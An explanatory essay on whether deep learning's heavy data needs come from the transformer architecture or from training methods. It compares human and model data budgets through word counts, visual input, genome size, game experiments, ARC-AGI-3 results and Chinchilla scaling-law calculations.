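# The data inefficiency of deep learning: a limit of the transformer or a fixable shortfall

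## What data efficiency means and which parts of a system could cause its lack

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, do badly on this measure, learning from thousands to about a million times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Essentially all of them use one design, the transformer, which a team based mostly at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Researchers disagree about whether the transformer causes this inefficiency. If it does, it may be a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it but a sufficiently different design would be better. Otherwise, better training or better data could close much of the gap without a new design.

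### How a transformer predicts text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08 after "so long and thanks for". To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

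In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens. The model is a neural network, a large calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token's meaning, and adds information about its position. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Every layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position on its own. The network then uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token.

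Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the attention step as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

At each position the network multiplies the current list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V hold these vectors for all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for that pair of positions. Softmax turns one position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at that position is the weighted average of the values.

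Suppose the tokens are "Ana", "slept" and "she", the keys have length 4, and the query at "she" scores 4 against "Ana", 0 against "slept" and 2 against "she". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Two thirds of the new vector at "she" therefore comes from "Ana", and later layers can use this connection. In a language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model could see the token it has to predict.

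The transformer replaced the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary called the state. Information from the first token has to pass through every state update in between to reach the thousandth. The transformer's attention mechanism connects the two tokens in a single step. It also lets the hardware process all positions of a training text at once, which Vaswani and colleagues gave as a main reason for dropping recurrence.

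### How developers train one

The parameters start at random values. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining, the first and longest stage, to a guessing game in which the model predicts each token of a huge body of text and an algorithm corrects it after each failure. The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Gradient descent, the training algorithm, repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Researchers judge the result by the loss, the average penalty on text held out from training, because a network can score well on its training text by memorizing it.

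The Olmo 3 family of models is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the whole process of training it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. Post-training follows, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning then takes pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines by its use of a fixed rule-based checker instead of a learned judge of quality. For example, the model generates several attempts at a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers,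 and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

A trained model can also learn a task from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. If a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French translation of the fourth word.

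### Three quantities that share the name

For a single task, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, give data efficiency an exact form, the minimal sample size:

$$N^{*}=\text{the smallest } n \text{ for which } \min_{s\in S} L(s,n)\le\epsilon$$

Here s is one combination of learning rate and random seed from a fixed grid S, and L(s, n) is the loss, on examples outside the training set, of a network trained with that combination on n examples. N* is the smallest training set size at which the network learns the task to within the tolerance ε with at least one combination. Adding better training settings to the grid can lower N* but never raise it, so any measured N* depends on both the network and how it was trained.

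With language models, people use the term for three different counts.

Data efficiency can refer to how much unique data pretraining from scratch requires. Repeated text counts only once, though developers often make several passes, or epochs, over the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) got the best results from a 300-million-parameter model by passing 16 times over 200 million tokens. That run processed 3.2 billion tokens but required only 200 million unique ones. Headline token counts for commercial models usually don't make clear whether they include repeated text.

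Another count is the extra data that a new skill requires after pretraining. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this data is harder to excuse than the pretraining data, which arguably makes up for what evolution gave humans. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas a pretrained model, on Patel's account, needs the work of hundreds of experts for each skill. Reinforcement learning makes the data harder to count, since Patel puts the number of attempts per task at hundreds to thousands. The attempts use computation, while the tasks and checkers take human effort, so a method can use little of one and a lot of the other.

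The last count is the number of examples a model needs in its prompt, and models often do well with a handful. The essay *The Trap of the Three Buckets* points out that a child who recognizes dogs after seeing one has already spent years learning about objects, faces, animals and movement. A model's quick learning from a prompt likewise depends on earlier training on trillions of tokens, so it is weak evidence about how efficiently the model learned during that training.

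The size of an improvement in data efficiency may depend on which training data is counted. Kim and colleagues estimated that their best recipe cut the need for pretraining data by a factor of 5.17. When they applied related methods to further training on mathematical text, training on 4 billion tokens gave better results than the ordinary procedure did on 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold gain.

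### Five possible causes

Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, divided a learning system into its architecture, learning algorithm, starting parameter values and cost function in a conversation with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* objects that such lists leave out the learner's experience. Adding experience gives five possible causes of data inefficiency, if "starting values" broadly means whatever a learner knows before training begins.

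The architecture is the model's fixed pattern of computation, such as attention, recurrence or a mixture of them. It matters for data efficiency because many solutions fit any finite training set equally well, and the architecture helps determine which one the model learns. Researchers call this built-in preference an inductive bias. Testing the architecture's effect requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to this at full scale. It replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with recurrent ones, kept nearly everything else the same, and reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens.

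The training algorithm covers gradient descent and related choices such as the number of epochs and the strength of regularization (any technique that discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training text). Model size also belongs here, because a larger transformer is still a transformer. Depth is harder to classify because it can affect which problems a transformer is able to solve. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems that are probably out of reach at any fixed depth. Increasing width has no comparable effect unless the width grows impractically fast.

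Another possible cause is the objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Marblestone suspects this part, though he calls his view a hunch. Machine learning favours simple objectives such as next-token prediction, while he thinks evolution may have given the brain many specialized ones that switch on at different stages of development.

Data can differ in medium (text, video, the results of actions) and in who chooses it. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* argues that interventions, such as a child dropping a spoon, rule out hypotheses that passive observation does not. The layout of text also affects how much data a network needs. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 5 (keeping only the remainder after division by 5) in sequences of up to 20 numbers. The network needed about 2 million sequences when the training data attached the running total to each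 number as it came in, but 1,700 were enough when the data listed the running totals after the whole sequence.

Prior knowledge is what a learner knows or assumes before it starts learning. No learner is efficient in every possible world, and a fast one is fast because its assumptions suit the world it is in. A language model begins pretraining with random parameters. How much a newborn begins with is disputed. Patel points out that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold a frontier model's parameters, and suggests that evolution supplied good settings and loss functions instead. If so, part of what looks like inherited knowledge is actually a better objective.

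### Three readings of "a limit of the transformer"

People who call data inefficiency a limit of the transformer may mean that the architecture cannot represent the right solution, that it can represent the solution but needs a lot of data to learn it, or that it needs that much data only under today's training methods. These claims require different evidence.

A proof can support the claim about representation. The standard example is state tracking, which means keeping track of a situation as it changes. In a shell game with five cups and a long list of swaps, a recurrent network can update its state once per swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and Merrill and colleagues explain that attention cannot combine a long series of swaps in a way that fully respects their order. The transformer could handle one swap per layer, but then the number of layers would have to grow with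 the list. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of constant depth, while the shell game is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists believe but have not proved, such a transformer cannot solve the shell game for lists of every length.

The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length and answers given without intermediate steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what changes when the model can write out its working first, which is known as chain of thought. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, including the shell game. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the transformer can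 solve almost nothing more than it could without them.

A network with a representational limit cannot express the solution to a task, however much data it gets. In an experiment, its error would stop falling as examples were added, but would disappear if the architecture changed or the model could write out its steps. Language models don't fit this pattern well, because people mostly see them improve slowly with more text. However, Merrill and colleagues argue that greater expressive power should reduce data needs even on unrelated tasks, so representational limits and data inefficiency may be connected.

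With slow learning, by contrast, the transformer succeeds given enough examples, but needs many more than a rival under an equally thorough search over training settings. When Ebrahimi and colleagues made this comparison on the modulo-5 task, an LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, needed 80 sequences in its best layout, while the transformer needed 1,700 in its own, a ratio of about 21 to one. If they had compared the two only in the LSTM's best layout, the ratio would have been 25,000 to one, so the choice of data can greatly inflate a difference between architectures. These are also toy problems, chosen because they require only state tracking.

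Good performance on the training set does not show that a network can represent a solution, since the network may have memorized the answers. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to compose rearrangements of three objects fitted its training sequences but failed on new ones. That result alone is equally consistent with slow learning and with an inability to represent the solution, and only success with more data would settle which it was.

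Kim and colleagues found support for the remaining explanation, that today's methods are at fault, by changing the training while keeping the transformer and its data fixed. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they made weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, up to about 30 times stronger than usual and averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, known as an ensemble. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique data to match the result, a factor called a data multiplier. This shows that some of the inefficiency came from the training recipe, though a factor of five is small compared with a gap of thousands.

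It also doesn't settle how the architectures compare, because stronger regularization and ensembles might help a recurrent network just as much. An experiment could separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe by giving both architectures the improved training. If the transformer's disadvantage shrinks, the old recipe caused part of it. If both improve by the same factor, the disadvantage comes from the architecture, at least under every method tried so far.

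## How much more data models need than people

The data gap between models and people depends on what counts as a person's training data. Counting only words gives the largest ratios of model data to human data. Estimates of human data that include sensory input range from far more than a language model gets to far less.

### Counting words

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

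$$2{,}000\times16\times365\times18\approx 210\text{ million words,}$$

which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion is a million times, so his phrase "close to a million fold" fits the upper part of the range. Treating a word as one token slightly understates the human side, but not by enough to matter.

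Research on child language gives similar numbers. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that the speech around a child amounts to roughly a million words a month at most, and about 100,000 for children who hear little. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have heard or read 400 million words in total. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, use a figure of under 100 million words by the onset of adolescence for children in the United States. They organize BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words.

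| Person | Words | Model's training text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literate 20-year-old, upper bound (Frank) | 400 million | Chinchilla, 1 trillion tokens | 2,500 |
| Five-year-old, lower bound (Frank) | 6 million | GPT-3, 500 billion tokens | 83,000 |
| American child at adolescence (Wilcox and colleagues) | under 100 million | Llama 3, 15 trillion tokens | over 150,000 |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | Frontier models, 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1 million |

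Frank's two rows match his summary of three to five orders of magnitude. The later rows are higher mostly because training sets have grown more than tenfold since 2023, not because models have become worse learners.

All of these ratios need careful interpretation because they compare how much text each learner received, not how much it needed. Much of a model's training text also covers things that no single person learns. Wilcox and colleagues note that web-scale training sets contain dozens of languages, and that 17 percent of Llama 3's training data was computer code.

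A better comparison would measure how much data models and people each need to acquire the same ability, and the answer depends on the ability. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations and could not learn from their prompts. However, the best BabyLM entries came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Frank adds that researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones, which could distort the measured gap.

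### Counting the senses

Word counts leave out most of the information children get from seeing, hearing and touching things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that including it reverses the comparison. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone.

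In a 2024 version of the estimate, LeCun assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours:

$$2\times10^{6}\times10\times16{,}000\times3{,}600\approx1.15\times10^{15}\text{ bytes.}$$

He compared this with a training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so by his estimate the child had received 57 times as many bytes. The more recent figure of 10¹⁴ bytes implies slightly less than one byte per fibre per second, if the other assumptions stay the same.

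Recordings from animals support the lower rate. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements of 13 to 21 bits a second for the output cells of guinea pig retinas. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice. Ten bits a second is a reasonable round number, an eighth of what LeCun assumed in 2024.

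Several other assumptions in the estimate also need correcting. The table starts with LeCun's 2024 calculation, extended to age 12, and shows the changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Visual data as a multiple of the training text |
|---|---|
| None (LeCun's 2024 figures, extended to age 12) | 170 |
| Training text of 40 trillion tokens, not 10 trillion | 43 |
| 10 bits per fibre per second, not 10 bytes | 5.4 |
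| The second eye adds 20 percent, not 100, because the two views overlap | 3.2 |
| 200 million waking seconds, not 173 million | 3.7 |
| 4 bits of information per token, not 16 bits of storage | 15 |

The result is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of vision against 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text, a ratio of 15. A good predictor of English needs only about one bit per character, and a token has about four characters, so a token contains about four bits of information, much less than the space it takes up on disk. The calculation removes redundancy from the text but not from vision, where most of what the eye sends in one second resembles what it sent the second before. Removing it from vision too would lower the ratio by an unknown amount.

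The answer also depends on where along the visual pathway one measures information. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate that the senses gather about 10⁹ bits a second, mostly at the light receptors of the eye. At that rate, a 12-year-old has received over a thousand times as much information as the training text contains. *The restless brain* gives lower rates of 10⁶ bits a second leaving the retina and only 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The child would have received about as much visual information as the text contains at the retinal rate, and 1/80 as much at the cortical rate.

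Patel counts in tokens instead, and estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. For 10 to 100 billion, that is roughly 30 to 300 tokens per waking second. By this count, people still learn from at most a hundredth as much data as frontier models. This is compatible with the estimate in bits because the units differ so much. If the optic nerves carry 12 million bits a second, each of Patel's tokens stands for at least 40,000 bits, while a token of text holds about four bits. A full comparison would also have to include the images and video that many current models train on.

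Comparing blind and sighted people can test whether the quantity of sensory data matters, without choosing a unit to measure it. Patel points out that people blind from birth may lack skills tied to sight but have the same general intelligence as others. If intelligence depended on a huge stream of visual data, they should learn much less well. Deafblind people, who can learn language through touch, lack both of the senses that carry the most information. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But he offers no count, and signing is a full language that a child can see all day.

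These cases are strong evidence against explaining human learning by the number of bits that reach the eye, but weaker evidence against explaining it by sensory experience in general. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when something falls, and a text-only model does none of this. A small amount of this kind of experience could matter more than a large amount of video. Frank lists such experience as one of three possible explanations of the gap, along with evolved knowledge and the social, interactive way children receive language.

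### What evolution could have supplied

Another common reply is that evolution did a newborn's pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small for this, and the calculation supports that objection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound for the brain of about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, with about 5 bits of strength each. Specifying every strength would take 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 80,000 times what the genome can hold. Evolution therefore cannot have set each connection individually, the way pretraining sets a model's parameters.

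It could still have saved the learner a lot of data, because even a short instruction can greatly reduce what has to be learned. Convolutional networks, a design for processing images, apply the same small set of detectors at every position. This takes a few lines of code, and the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of the picture. Frank describes two proposals of this kind: that infants have inborn "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, and that their brain architecture makes such knowledge form quickly.

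Information theory limits how much data such instructions could save an ideal learner. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that averages over every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose that a rival learner starts with built-in knowledge that takes K bits to write down. On any sequence x, the total penalty L, measured in bits, then satisfies

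$$L_{\text{ideal}}(x)\le L_{\text{rival}}(x)+K.$$

If we compare Solomonoff induction with a newborn and take K to be the 6 billion bits of the genome, ignoring the cell machinery that reads it, Solomonoff induction can predict worse than the newborn by an average of 0.1 bits per token for at most 60 billion tokens. Llama 3's training set was 250 times that size, so the amount of information in the genome does not by itself explain why models train on trillions of tokens. However, Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation. Evolution may have contributed a very long search for a few billion useful bits that a practical training method would struggle to find from text.

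### What happens when people lose their prior knowledge

An experiment can measure the value of prior knowledge, whether it comes from genes or from childhood, by making that knowledge useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed the game's appearance without changing its underlying structure. For each version they recruited 120 people online, who played it only once and were told nothing about the goal.

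| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces are usable | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but platforms and ladders also look different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
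| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the pictures. The most general knowledge helped players most, namely that distinct things are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. With every visual cue hidden, people moved almost at random and visited nine times as many distinct game states. Many quit, and the researchers had to raise the pay, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

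The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but not that people and machines would learn equally fast without it. Dubey and colleagues could compare the two only on a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for learning agents at the time. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers changed its textures to remove familiar cues. A reinforcement learning agent trained from scratch, with a bonus for exploring the unfamiliar, took about 4 million with either set of textures. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people in the original version and about 600 times as many once the cues were removed.

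Hiding every cue might have narrowed the gap between people and the agent further. In the main game, this made people take eleven times as long to finish. The same increase in the smaller game would bring them to 33,000 key presses, still about 120 times fewer than the agent. This is a rough extrapolation, and even players of the hardest version could still use what they knew about gravity and the arrow keys. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the controls as well, they had "an extremely hard time" themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent also dates from 2018, and later agents that learn a model of their environment need much less experience.

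Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Driving

Driving is a popular example of this gap. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, after 16 years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager, even counting all 16 years.

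Public mileage gives a rough check on Patel's range. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is about 70 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake. Neither figure measures training data, since a company need not train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Patel's range is plausible for Tesla, but it fits Waymo only if simulated miles are included.

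The two learners also differ in ways that have little to do with how they learn. A self-driving system has to fit on the car's computer, which limits its size, and companies want it to be much safer than a new driver. In principle, a developer could give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 16 years of video, games and reading, and then teach it to drive in a few dozen lessons. Nobody has shown this working, which makes the example hard to dismiss. If a known method could do it, that would probably have been easier than what Tesla and Waymo did. But the obstacle could be the amount of computation such a learner would need rather than a missing idea.

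### Adding one skill to a trained model

The fairest comparison starts after both learners have had a general education, so that evolution, childhood and pretraining all count as background.

To support his claim that each new skill takes hundreds of experts, Patel cites job listings from companies that sell training data to AI developers. The companies seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. These experts write example answers, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning, and developers spend billions of dollars a year on such work. ARC Prize Foundation (2026) similarly argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and the field provides exact feedback. The foundation considers this strange because human reasoning does not depend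 on knowledge of the field in this way.

This comparison avoids most of the objections to the others, but it is imprecise. Job listings show what developers buy, which may be far more than the minimum a model needs, because a small gain in reliability is worth a lot across millions of users. A developer may also want a model to handle every kind of securities filing, while a junior lawyer learns a few kinds and asks for help with the rest. Nobody has published how many examples a trained model and an educated person each need to reach the same standard in the same profession. Patel's figures suggest a gap of perhaps a hundredfold in expert effort, far smaller than the millionfold gap in word counts.

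Models sometimes need only about as much instruction as a person does, or less. A model given the documentation for an unfamiliar programming library will often use the library correctly straight away, and the same is true of a new notation or the local conventions of a software project. These examples leave open whether a model can also learn things that nobody has explained.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

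The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed a test for this, also called ARC-AGI-3. It has 135 small games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a handful of possible actions and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To check that each game is new, the designers test whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions. If it could, the games are probably too alike.

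The score depends on how many actions the player takes to finish each level when playing a game for the first time. Each action yields one more observation, so the test measures data efficiency fairly directly. A model can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. The claim that humans can solve all of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. In the 25 games with published results, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The foundation's scoring documentation sets the human baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it.

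In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* recorded early model scores of only 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The models often identified what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for one from their training. Sometimes they beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

By September the results had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. So the best models can now learn a small, unfamiliar environment with about as little experience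 as the people who succeed at it.

Those scores depend on what the model can remember. The foundation's standard setup carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with this setup and 98.6 percent with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The difference persists in newer models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent in the standard setup, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

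It is harder to say how much training went into this ability. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' models had seen many similar puzzles before taking the two earlier versions of the test. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the test's numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it. Developers could also generate thousands of practice games for the new version, and the scores can't show whether they did. Practice on the older puzzles doesn't seem to be enough, since Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on the previous version and 2.55 percent on the new one. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are small, have fixed rules and goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

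These results weaken any claim that today's models cannot learn quickly, but they don't refute Patel's point about adding skills. During a game the model's parameters stay fixed, and everything it learns is in its context, meaning the text and stored reasoning available to it. A person who has worked out a game can usually play it again the next week, but the model has to work it out again unless someone saves its notes or trains it further. Developers hire the experts for that further training.

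## How much data a larger transformer can save under the standard scaling law

Larger models generally need less data to reach a given loss, and the human brain probably has far more synapses than any current language model has parameters. Size could therefore explain some of the gap in data efficiency between models and people. The best-known scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data, lets us calculate how much.

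### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more data. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

to their losses. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their conclusions.

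E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because a text can continue in more than one way. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer that has only N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents determine how fast the terms shrink. With α at 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes 21 percent of the size term.

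Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published plot and found that these constants fit the points badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. Their fit gives α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, so unlimited size would have lowered the loss about as much as unlimited data.

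### The most that extra parameters can save

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model with twice the parameters gets half the tokens. The loss is lowest where a slightly larger N reduces the size term by exactly as much as the correspondingly smaller D increases the data term:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this compute-optimal point, the size term is β/α times the data term. The loss above E is therefore (1 + β/α) times the data term. If N now grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by that factor without raising the total. The amount of data that gives the same loss, D∞, satisfies

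$$\frac{B}{D_\infty^{\beta}}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D_\infty}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the exponents matter, because A, B and E cancel. The published constants give a saving of 8.5 times, and the refit gives 7.1.

Other fits help check whether the result depends on these particular runs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the law to a different collection of web text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted it to newer models at two strengths of weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, which lets the two terms interact. The power cancels in the derivation,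 so the same formula applies.

| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | 0.300 | 0.427 | 7.9 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 0.297 | 0.525 | 6.9 times |
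| Videau and colleagues, first set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates the saving at about ten times and says that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and the table supports him. Since he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, he concludes they must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

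The limit applies to a model that starts at the compute-optimal point. Developers often train smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run, and enlarging these models would save more data. Under the refit constants, an infinitely large model could match Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with 11 times less data. It could match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text with about 170 times less data. That is still 90 billion tokens, 450 times Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

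Under the law, an infinitely large transformer that made one pass over 200 million tokens, roughly the amount a human learns from, would be very weak by current standards. It would predict text about as well as a model with 55 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens.

One weakness in Patel's inference is that the law predicts loss, while he compares models with people on general ability. Language models were already better than people at next-token prediction in 2022, according to an essay on the forum LessWrong. A well-read adult might therefore have a worse loss than a model and still reason better. The law has no term for reasoning, so it cannot show how much data a transformer would need to reason as well as a person.

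### The argument from the size of the brain

The same LessWrong essay argues that size is a large part of the explanation. It puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. AI developers have limited computation, so they balance model size against data. An animal's lifetime limits how much data it can learn from, but evolution could add synapses, though these use more energy. Brains therefore ended up with a very large N and a very small D, which would be wasteful for an AI company but works well for an animal.

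Treating a synapse as a parameter assumes that the two do about the same amount of useful work. This could undercount the brain, since the essay cites a 2021 study that needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. But much of that detail may do nothing useful, just as a physical model of a transistor needs 22 parameters even though the transistor works as a simple switch. The study also did not test how many neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. And artificial networks can reuse the same parameters at many positions, while the brain needs separate copies.

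The comparison further assumes that the whole brain contributes to the ability being compared, although many of its synapses serve vision and movement. It also assumes that a brain's loss would fall with size at the rate measured for transformers.

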